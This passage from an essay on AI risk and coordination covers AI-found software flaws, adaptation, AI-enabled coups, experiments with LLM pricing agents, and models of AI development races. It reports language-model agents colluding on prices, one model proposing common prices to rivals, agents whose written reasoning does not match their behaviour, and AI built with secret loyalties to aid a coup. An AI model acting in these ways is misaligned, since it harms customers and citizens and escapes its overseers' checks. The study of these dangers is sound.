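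Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that there was "mass activity" by attackers soon after the release, and noted that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. Yet SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attackers had exploited the flaws but not on a mass scale. The two reports are compatible if most of the activity was probing or failed attempts. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted to the flaws of what people were calling "Black October". That is hard to settle because October would have looked equally quiet whether the precautions had worked or the danger had been exaggerated.

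The episode is evidence for adaptation. Researchers used AI to find the danger before criminals are known to have done so, and thousands of organisations responded within days without a treaty or a central command. But most of the response needed little cooperation, because an operator who updates a server protects it whatever other operators do. Keeping the flaws secret did require cooperation from everyone who knew about them, and it failed. Operators also had little time to recover. By 26 October, researchers had revealed another serious PHP flaw, this time with no emergency update, according to *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

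Later attacks could be harder to contain because attackers could combine automated tools with cheap open models. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as the early internet did. When malicious programs first spread between computers online, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

Defenders recovered without restricting access to computers. They paid people to report flaws, made browsers and operating systems safer, and got better at installing updates. Software that finds flaws on a scale no human can match has been freely available for years, and defenders could use it more effectively than attackers because they could examine their own systems more closely. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the same kinds of defence can work against attackers who use AI, if people invest in them. But they acknowledge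 that many essential services remain poorly defended, which shows that knowing about a safeguard doesn't ensure that people will use it.

A hospital that takes years to adopt AI may avoid some accidents, but it may take just as long to adopt AI for its own defence. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can do harm without going through slow organisational change, so they want governments to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses find their weaknesses before attackers do.

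### How many failures can a society learn from?

Institutions usually adapt by learning from failures, which works only if people survive the failures and have time to respond before the next one. For example, John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) cites an official count of 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed more than 2,500 people. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and an effective one only in 1852, but the country could withstand the delay because each explosion destroyed only one boat.

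Suppose society needs to see three serious failures before it adopts good rules, and that one serious failure in ten is unrecoverable. The chance of surviving all three is 0.9³, or about 73%. If half are unrecoverable, the chance falls to 12.5%. Failures can also come faster than reforms, as when new dangerous inventions appeared while society was still responding to earlier ones.

AI could also leave society with fewer warnings, because systems with the same flaw can fail together. The University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), which presents a report written with Zurich Insurance Group, warns that even systems that seem independent can share such flaws. A hundred hospitals that make different mistakes in different years give one another a hundred warnings, but they may get only one if they all rely on the same faulty model.

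Kapoor and Narayanan reply that resilience means preparing before harm occurs. Society can also learn some of the lessons from near misses, as it may have done with PHP. If two of the three lessons come from near misses, society has to survive only one serious failure, and its chances rise from 73% to 90% in the milder case and from 12.5% to 50% in the harsher one. Kapoor and Narayanan also oppose relying on a few companies or governments to keep powerful AI to themselves. A single discovery that made such models cheap to build could suddenly end that arrangement, and a society that had relied on it would face the new dangers with no practice. They think wide access spreads out the shocks and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. An agreement to slow development, like the one people sought in 2026, might also help, but only if people used the extra time to build defences.

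The AI Futures Project supports much of this programme, including accident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation, but its members object to waiting for clear evidence before doing more. They recall that in early March 2020, many people still considered a global COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to act on, although the virus was already spreading exponentially. Countries that reacted late could still recover. After a catastrophe of the kind Bostrom describes, or an irreversible loss of control, nobody would be able to apply the lesson, and wider access to AI could make the first such failure more likely. The case for adaptation is therefore persuasive for accidents, fraud and most cyberattacks, where losses are limited and frequent, but much weaker for dangers that may give only one warning or none.

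## The case that hard coordination also protects people

A society may not get a second chance after a successful coup, because the people who seize power can stop everyone else from acting on what they have learned. But coups are hard to organise, because the plotters have to find one another, keep their plan secret and trust that nobody will back out. Poor coordination hinders cartels too. Those who hold the fifth position therefore count it as part of society's safety margin.

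### People who can refuse

Each additional person a plot needs makes it more likely to be exposed. Suppose each recruit has a 5% chance of informing the authorities. A plot with 100 recruits has a 0.6% chance of staying secret (0.95¹⁰⁰). If AI did the work of 90 of them, the chance would rise to about 60%.

Plotters who succeed still need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and an order fails if enough of these people refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone who helps build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, so that it serves an army normally until the coup. A few people with sole access to the most capable AI could plan and hack far better than anyone trying to stop them. Such a coup would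 be deliberate and could happen quickly, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing their importance gradually, without anyone intending it.

Engineers could design AI to refuse illegal orders, as a soldier can. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that AI that does what its user wants would reliably help with wrongdoing. They say many current methods of making AI follow human intentions plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although other methods could in principle avoid this. Their argument complicates Shulman and Christiano's hope that faithful AI will warn leaders about disasters, because an AI adviser that faithfully serves a president might also help that president cancel an election.

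A commenter on the coup argument pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI to take power for them, and couldn't easily use people to control it in the meantime. If the AI had goals of its own, it might keep the power. This risk gives careful plotters a reason to hesitate, but it makes an attempt by careless ones even more dangerous.

### How a cartel holds together

Researchers can test whether AI makes price-fixing easier, though they can't run experiments on coups. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers. When they compete, they charge about 1.33 and each earns 0.08 a round. If they all charge 2.05, as a monopoly would, each earns 0.20 at the customers' expense. But if one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and each of the others earns 0.08.

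The sellers' problem resembles the one on the lake, except that the public benefits when they fail to solve it. To keep prices high, they have to notice a price cut and punish it. If they respond by competing from then on, the seller who cut the price gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later round, so two rounds of punishment cancel the gain.

Competition law mostly targets agreements between people, so it may not cover software that learns to keep prices high without one. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs could learn this by trial and error. In the main experiments, two programs chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have earned. If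 one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own price for a while, then gradually returned to the high price. When the programs gave little weight to future profits, which made punishment less effective, that share fell to 16%.

These programs learned slowly. At one typical setting, they took about 850,000 rounds to stabilize, or almost a century for a shop that changes its prices every hour.

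Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two GPT-4-based agents in a similar market for 300 rounds. They did 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions, both of which told the agents to maximise long-run profit without mentioning cooperation. Prices rose above the competitive level with both sets. They rose further, bringing profits close to a monopoly's, when the instructions repeated the profit goal instead of mentioning that a lower price usually sells more.

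The agents wrote notes to themselves between rounds, sometimes warning against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings mattered, Fish and colleagues rewound the market, replaced an agent's plan with such a warning and ran the market again. The agent then charged more. The researchers also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken the threat of punishment, but average prices hardly changed (1.685 compared with 1.689). In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Its average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

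### High prices without a cartel

A high price doesn't prove that anyone is enforcing it. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Only one of nine language-model agents with no special training for the task punished the cut.

Several of the others misjudged the market. When the experimenters multiplied every price and cost by ten, as if switching to a smaller currency unit, these agents moved closer to the competitive price or further from it, although nothing about the competition had changed. Most agents that wrote about price wars never carried one out. The exception was GPT-5.2, which matched the cheat's price cut in full, but only two of its eight sessions ended with cartel-like prices.

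How long high prices would last depends partly on whether sellers defend them. If nobody does, the first seller to notice can profit by undercutting the others. Training might teach AI agents to defend high prices. Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, and in four of nine training runs the model learned to match price cuts well enough to sustain a cartel with a copy of itself.

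### What breaks up the high prices

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 to test which differences between sellers lower prices. The researchers told "patient" agents to value future profits and "short-sighted" agents to focus mainly on present ones.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
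| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Cooperation mostly collapsed as the number of sellers grew, as it does among people, but Lee found plenty of it among four sellers. When all four used a Claude model, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly. Four Gemini models captured 72% and four DeepSeek models 24%. Four GPT models captured none, because their prices drifted above what a monopoly would charge. Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average, although a market with one of each was less collusive than the average market with four of the same. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently.

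How a company sets up its pricing agent also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents could keep prices high if they chose a price every round after seeing their rivals' past prices. Prices moved towards competitive levels when agents facing each other saw only a summary of past results and set a pricing plan for the next 25 rounds.

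Allowing agents to talk makes collusion worse. In a simulated auction described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Jurcys and Fenwick mention a February 2026 test by the company Andon Labs, in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked".

Evidence from real markets is thinner. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in areas with only two stations. Profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This fits the laboratory results, though it doesn't show what the software had learned.

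### Cheats that are hard to catch

Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP*, gives a general reason to expect AI to help cartels. A seller whose sales drop may not know whether a rival has cheated or customers have bought less. Maymin argues that with many products and sellers, companies can't punish cheats reliably because working this out takes more computing power than they have. AI would supply the extra computing power they need.

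The proof doesn't fully support the paper's title. It relies on the conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find, and on the assumption that catching cheats in real markets is one of these problems. In the example meant to show how hard detection is, the sellers have agreed on one price and can see everyone's prices, so any of them could spot a cheat immediately.

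Part of the theory holds even without the proof. In 1964 the economist George Stigler identified secret price-cutting as a cartel's main difficulty, and software that detects hidden discounts would help cartels overcome it. Forethought's confidential monitoring could detect cheating on a cartel agreement as easily as cheating on a treaty.

Governments can restore some of the difficulty. Many competition authorities offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses, deliberately putting members in the same position as Tanya and Cinque. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) explores ways to adapt such methods to AI agents. Keppo and colleagues suggest limiting the data that competitors share and encouraging them to use different algorithms.

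Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. It affected the behaviour of GPT-5-mini in tests by Keppo and colleagues, but in another experiment Lee describes, only outside enforcement reduced collusion. Inspectors can't rely on an agent's written reasoning either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that even the model whose explanations best matched its behaviour kept prices above the competitive level.

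### Can the tools favour defence?

Forethought worries that its tools might help cartels and coup plotters, and might also make people more selfish. Today, people who want others to cooperate with them have a reason to be kind and dependable, and automated deals could weaken it.

A service that introduces people with shared goals must know what they want. If many others can see this information, governments and companies can use it for surveillance, but if nobody can, criminals can use the service to find one another. Software that looks for weaknesses in an organisation's rules could help members fix them, but it could also help someone exploit them to take control.

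Forethought proposes building the coordination tools that favour defence. It expects that software for discussing group decisions openly will be hard to misuse, and it wants everyone to have access to the software that checks rules. It also argues that someone will build coordination tools anyway, probably with less care, and that the public could use them to organise against cartels and coups. It still calls the balance of harms and benefits an open question.

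One reader replied that society could become more vulnerable even if AI systems gained no advantage over people, just as online banking gives hackers more ways to steal. The reader was especially worried that a capable AI with harmful goals might recruit simpler, obedient systems.

Equal access to new tools may not be enough. Suppose conspirators attempt 100 serious plots a year and defenders stop 90% of them, so ten succeed. New tools triple the number of attempts and help defenders stop 95%. The defenders have halved their failure rate, but 15 plots now succeed. They would have to stop almost 97% to keep the number at ten. If a single successful plot could do irreversible harm, society needs to know how many attempts the tools will encourage as well as which side they help more.

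A Forethought writer suggested running older, cheaper AI models alongside newer ones and investigating any disagreement between them. This could expose a newer model that was secretly working against its users, but it would not help if two companies' AI systems were arranging a cartel that their owners wanted.

### One dominant power or several

Alexander and Bostrom both look to a strong central power for protection. The fifth position concerns what happens if that power has the wrong goals.

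In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one of them defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to protect themselves by joining a coalition, as small countries do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several powers would be safer than one.

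The conclusion depends on how many allies people need. If each of 20 independent systems has a 10% chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. If people need four allies out of the 20, the chance is 13%. If they need 20 out of 100, it falls to about 0.2%, because the share of friendly systems in a larger group is more likely to be close to 10%. Having many systems also helps much less if they share a flaw from their training, because then they may all be friendly or all hostile.

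The draft includes a simple model of how one system could come to dominate. The first system wins if it can prepare an attack before the second has appeared and built a defence. Suppose the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defence takes three. If the second system appears 15 days after the first, its defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. If it appears 60 days after the first, the attack is ready before it exists, and the first system wins. A long lead therefore favours domination by one system, even when defence is much quicker than attack.

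A single power could also make its mistakes permanent. Suppose any government has a 2% chance each decade of becoming a tyranny that its own citizens cannot remove. A world government would then have an 18% chance of becoming one within a century, and no outsiders would be left to help. With ten independent governments, at least one would probably become a tyranny, but the chance that all ten did would be far below one in a million. The countries that stayed free could shelter refugees and show that another way of life was possible.

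This comparison leaves out the chance that a tyranny conquers its neighbours and the chance of war between the powers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could die as bystanders in a long conflict between superintelligences, and that a single power might be safer if such conflicts were likely enough. Several powers would therefore protect people best if they coordinated well enough to avoid war but not well enough to combine against everyone else. Easier bargaining would help them avoid war, but it would also help them combine.

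### The same obstacles hold back defenders

People who want to stop a coup or break up a cartel also have to cooperate, which is usually harder for them because there are many more of them. A few companies can share the profits of a cartel, while millions of customers each lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Citizens who oppose a tyrant face an assurance game, because protesting is much safer for each person when thousands of others turn up. Forethought notes that tyrants have tried to limit people's networks for this reason, and that small groups with clear interests already find one another more easily than large groups do.

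Hard coordination therefore protects people best when those who would harm them also need many people to cooperate. AI could reduce that need even if nobody builds any of Forethought's tools. Plotters who replaced 90 of their 100 recruits with software would have far fewer people to coordinate. The citizens who might resist them would find organizing as hard as before, so leaving coordination difficult would protect the plotters.

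This is a good reason to help large groups organise openly while keeping it difficult for a few powerful people to make secret deals. The two aims can conflict, because the competition law that hinders cartels may also hinder AI developers who want to agree to slow down. A regulator could permit such an agreement and still forbid price-fixing, but it would need to see enough of the developers' dealings to tell the two apart.

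## What models of technology races predict

A regulator has good reason to let AI developers agree to slow down if competition is pushing them to take more risk than they want. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models to work out when this happens. The models can show whether the danger grows or shrinks when the stakes rise, a new rival enters or one developer pulls ahead, and which assumptions the answer depends on. Because the modelers choose the numbers, the results can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is.

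### Trading safety for speed

Many papers build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

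*μ* measures how much skill matters. When it is small, the teams are almost equally capable, and a team can easily win by skimping on safety. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* changes two things:

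- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team is then better off by *e*. The benefit is *εse*/*μ*.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now less likely to work. The cost is *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting corners until the cost equals the benefit, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

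or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* = *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Four teams choose one quarter, and the risk is 75%. Extra teams add to the danger because each team is less likely to be the winner, so its own precautions are less likely to matter. The number of teams may stay small, however. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, found that only the most competitive teams enter a winner-takes-all race that requires heavy investment.

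Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate. The risk is 42% if both teams know both capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, since any more caution would let the second team overtake it, so a narrower lead means less safety.

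This result depends on the details of the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing for a dangerous military technology. States take drastic risks when they learn they are close together and compete less when they learn they are far apart. Overall, public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge in this model.

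### When a disaster costs more

Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of a disaster at 0, so their paper doesn't cover what happens as disasters get worse. The extension that follows is not in their paper. Suppose a disaster costs every team an extra *D*. The benefit of cutting corners is still *εse*/*μ*, because at equal safety levels a disaster is just as likely whoever wins. But a team that would have won anyway now loses 1 + *D* if its AI fails, so the cost rises to *ε*(1 + *D*)/*n*. The two are equal when

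*s* = *μ*(1 + *D*)/(*ne*).

This calculation only rules out small changes in safety, so large ones need a separate check. If a team sets its safety *uμ* below everyone else's, its payoff depends on its chance of winning multiplied by (1/*n* − *u*). With two teams, this product is 0.25 at *u* = 0, about 0.20 if the team is much less careful (*u* = 0.2), and about 0.22 if it is much more careful (*u* = −0.2). The product is also lower than at *u* = 0 for larger changes and for any number of teams, so no team gains by deviating. The formula applies when *μ*(1 + *D*) is at most *ne*; above that, every team chooses full safety.

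The table shows four teams with *μ* = *e* = 1. The expected loss is the risk of disaster multiplied by 1 + *D*, the difference between success and disaster for the winner.

| Extra cost of disaster (*D*) | Risk if teams know *D* | Expected loss if teams know *D* | Expected loss if teams think *D* is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.75 | 2.25 |
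| 3 | 0% | 0 | 3.00 |

Informed teams become safer each time the stakes rise. Their expected loss still grows at first, because the disaster gets worse faster than they reduce its risk, and then it falls to zero. Teams that underestimate the damage don't become safer, so their expected loss grows in proportion to the stakes.

*D* includes only the harm that the teams care about, so costs that fall on outsiders have the same effect as costs that teams underestimate. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so a disaster that kills a billion people may affect its decisions no more than one that only bankrupts it.

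Greater power makes informed teams safer only if the harm from a disaster grows faster than the value of winning. Doubling both *e* and 1 + *D* leaves *s* unchanged, so the risk stays the same while the loss doubles. This matters for AI because the abilities that could make it catastrophic, such as designing weapons or running an economy, are also reasons to want it first.

### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of those resources go into speed, and AGI arrives sooner but with a greater risk of catastrophe.

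Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner. The firms keep racing "because other firms are racing," Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Two firms could build AGI. Whoever builds it has a 50% chance of winning a prize and a 50% chance of causing a disaster that lowers each firm's payoff by 20. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives one firm's average payoff.

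| Prize | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −5 | −7.5 | −10 | Assurance game |
| 30 | 0 | 5 | −2.5 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50 | 0 | 15 | 2.5 | −10 | Both firms prefer the race |

With a prize of 10, a firm wants to stay out if its rival does, but will race if its rival races. With a prize of 30, a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, though both firms would be better off if neither raced. With a prize of 50, both firms prefer a race to no race, so there is no coordination failure between them, even though outsiders face a 50% risk of disaster.

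A worse disaster can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the prize is 30 and the loss from disaster rises from 20 to 40, racing alone yields −5 instead of 5, so a firm no longer wants to race unless its rival does. A worse disaster also reduces how much firms must trust each other to stay out of the race in an assurance game. With a prize of 10 and a loss of 20, a firm should stay out if it thinks the chance that its rival will stay out is more than one in three. If the loss is 40, that threshold falls to one in seven.

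But if a firm is certain its rival will race, the size of the loss from a disaster doesn't affect its decision. With a prize of 30, joining the race raises its average payoff by 7.5 whether the loss is 20 or 2,000, because joining doesn't change the chance of disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this conclusion in a model of when to deploy advanced AI, where the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. The paper also cites a finding by Growiec and Prettner that greater existential risk makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in reducing it.

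The cancellation requires that a firm's own choices don't affect the chance of disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's precautions do affect that chance if the team wins, so higher stakes make informed teams safer. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how much a careful developer can reduce the risk from its own systems. If nobody knows how to make the technology safe, high stakes can give a developer reason to hold back only if it thinks its rivals might do the same.

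Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can put more into both safety and speed, so a limit on computing power could raise the risk. In their model, a firm can also make the race safer by credibly committing to go slowly, since its rivals should respond by slowing down too.

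### Dilemma or assurance game?

Advocates of racing often describe the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on safety "seems fanciful". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this description, arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race.

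Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives five conditions to test for what he calls a structural tragedy: several independent actors, choices that harm others, obstacles to enforcement, and the two payoff conditions that define a prisoner's dilemma. Together, the two payoff conditions guarantee that everyone defects in a single round, even though all would prefer that everyone cooperate. When the actors are identical, this result occurs only if both conditions hold.

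Dasdan used a computer to check his proofs of these results, so the logic is sound. But his claim that AI development has this structure depends on payoff conditions that hold in just one row of the table above. The governance of transformative AI scores higher on his "Tragedy Index" than climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs, but the index rates how severe each condition seems and can't show which game people are playing. A bank run, for example, is closer to a failed assurance game, because customers who expect everyone else to leave their money in a sound bank have no reason to withdraw theirs.

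A model with a single choice between racing and stopping also leaves out the firms' chance to respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. There is no risk as long as neither firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. Once one does, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits could happen at any time. Each firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate *α* and reduces its rival's at a lower rate *β*.

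A firm that races moves faster, by 1 − *g*, than one that keeps pace with safety research. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If one firm speeds up and its rival's behaviour doesn't change, the faster firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)*α*. These two figures are the thresholds for the risk of disaster. Suppose a year at top speed raises a firm's profits by 20% and cuts its rival's by 10%, safety research moves at half that speed, and the risk is constant once a firm has passed the safe level.

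| Yearly risk of disaster while racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both earn more by racing, so they race |
| 5% to 10% | Both prefer to keep level with safety research, but may end up racing if each expects the other to |
| Above 10% | Racing forever is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does |

The firms no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, because whenever both prefer pacing (deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems advance), they can sustain it by threatening to race if the other breaks away. Restraint becomes easier as disaster becomes more likely, as in the extension of *Racing to the Precipice*. The amount of harm a disaster would do has no such effect, because the firms care only about their own profits. They would keep racing despite a 4% yearly risk of human extinction.

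Restraint may also come too late. Fudenberg and Koh assume that existing systems stay dangerous until safety research covers them, so even a complete pause doesn't remove the risk at once. If safety research has fallen far behind, the leading firm keeps racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth while the risk continued.

### Seeing what rivals do

A threat to race deters cheating only if firms notice the cheating in time. Fudenberg and Koh examined firms that develop models internally and reveal them only after a delay, during which a cheating firm can build a lead that its rival can't close. In the middle case, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the growth rates above and a discount rate of 12% a year, their formula allows a delay of up to about a year and a half when the yearly risk is 5.5%, and about six and a half years when it is 7%. These lengths depend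 on invented numbers, but the general pattern is that the less dangerous the technology seems, the sooner firms must be able to detect cheating. Independent evaluators who track unreleased models could shorten the delay.

An earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models a race in which a firm that stops can't restart, even if its rival carries on. If firms learn of each other's decisions immediately, and each knows the other is rational, they stop before the risk outweighs what either would gain by advancing alone. They may race until disaster is certain if they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops.

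Faster detection can also make things worse when trust is moderate. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped can wait for confirmation and gain ground in the meantime. If both firms wait, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes attractive again because a rival will quickly follow.

These results are compatible with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are before making a single choice. Fudenberg and Koh instead let firms learn what their rivals are doing, so a firm can reward restraint with restraint. An inspector could confirm to rivals that a developer had paused while revealing little about how advanced its models were.

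### When safety research or a lead raises the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait for the technology to become safer, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to give that state a lasting strategic advantage, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

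States can become more willing to use the powerful version when research makes it safer. In one example with low enmity, the states can refrain from using it if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of causing disaster. Below about 17%, they always use it. Research that reduces the danger from 21% to 16% therefore increases the overall chance that the race ends in disaster. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvement reduces the overall risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they are more willing to use the powerful version.

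Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms that go no faster than it allows give up less speed. Their result differs from that of Stafford and colleagues because safety research in Fudenberg and Koh's model raises the level of technology that firms can reach without risk, while Stafford and colleagues consider research that makes a dangerous option somewhat less dangerous. Safety research is most likely to backfire when it makes an option that everyone had feared seem worth the risk.

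A lead can also make a race safer or more dangerous. The trailing state holds back if enmity is moderate or it has little hope of winning, and the overall risk is then lower than in a close race. But a hostile state that is only somewhat behind will cut corners to catch up, and the leader may take more risks in response. Stafford and colleagues compare the trailing state to a runner who can win only by cheating. In that case, the risk falls if the trailing state catches up.

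In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a larger known lead always makes the leader safer, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the state that is behind can cause one too. The Stafford result is more relevant to AI if a trailing developer could release something dangerous before the leader finishes. In that case, a policy of staying ahead could increase the risk, unless the lead were so large that rivals gave up.

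*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal that a leading state could instead offer its rival. The leader shares other discoveries, and the rival agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The deal can work without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of winning are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

### Bigger budgets and richer societies

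AI could also multiply the effort that attackers and defenders put into a conflict. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined this in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), using simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both, when each side invests more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later.

To see why, suppose a software program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender are equally likely to find each one. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker succeeds about 9% of the time. If the chance is 50%, the attacker succeeds about 94% of the time. If it is 99%, the attacker's success rate falls back to about 9%, because the defender misses almost nothing.

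More capable AI could therefore make cyberattacks much worse before it makes them rare, even if both sides have equally good tools. The eventual improvement depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find, which slow-moving organisations may not do, and on the supply of flaws being limited. AI-written code may add flaws as fast as defenders remove them. The model also gives little reason to expect the same improvement for weapons that defenders can't patch against, such as a new germ with no vaccine.

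Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner give a different reason for optimism in the working paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026). They argue that faster technological progress can reduce the chance of humanity ever suffering an existential catastrophe, even if it increases the danger for a while. One reason is that society spends less time at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a 1% risk each year, the total risk is almost 10% over ten years but about 5% over five. The other reason is that richer people have less use for extra consumption and more to lose, so they are willing to give up more of their income for safety. Risk then rises with technology at first and later falls.

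The argument about time works only if the danger comes from remaining at a stage. If the danger comes from moving to the next stage, as when someone tests a new weapon for the first time, moving faster doesn't make any step safer. The argument about wealth assumes that society chooses its safety spending as a whole. Racing developers choose separately, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues they become safer only if disaster becomes worse relative to losing the race. Wealth might have that effect when the prize is money, which matters less to people who already have plenty. It is much less likely to when the prize is military power, because a richer state can fear its rival just as much as a poorer state can.

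## Do more capable AI agents coordinate better?

The models of technology races assume that firms and states can work out what is in their interest and act on it. Krier assumes the same of AI agents, which in his system would negotiate millions of bargains for their owners. Researchers can test this assumption by putting several AI agents in a game and measuring how close they come to the best result for the group.

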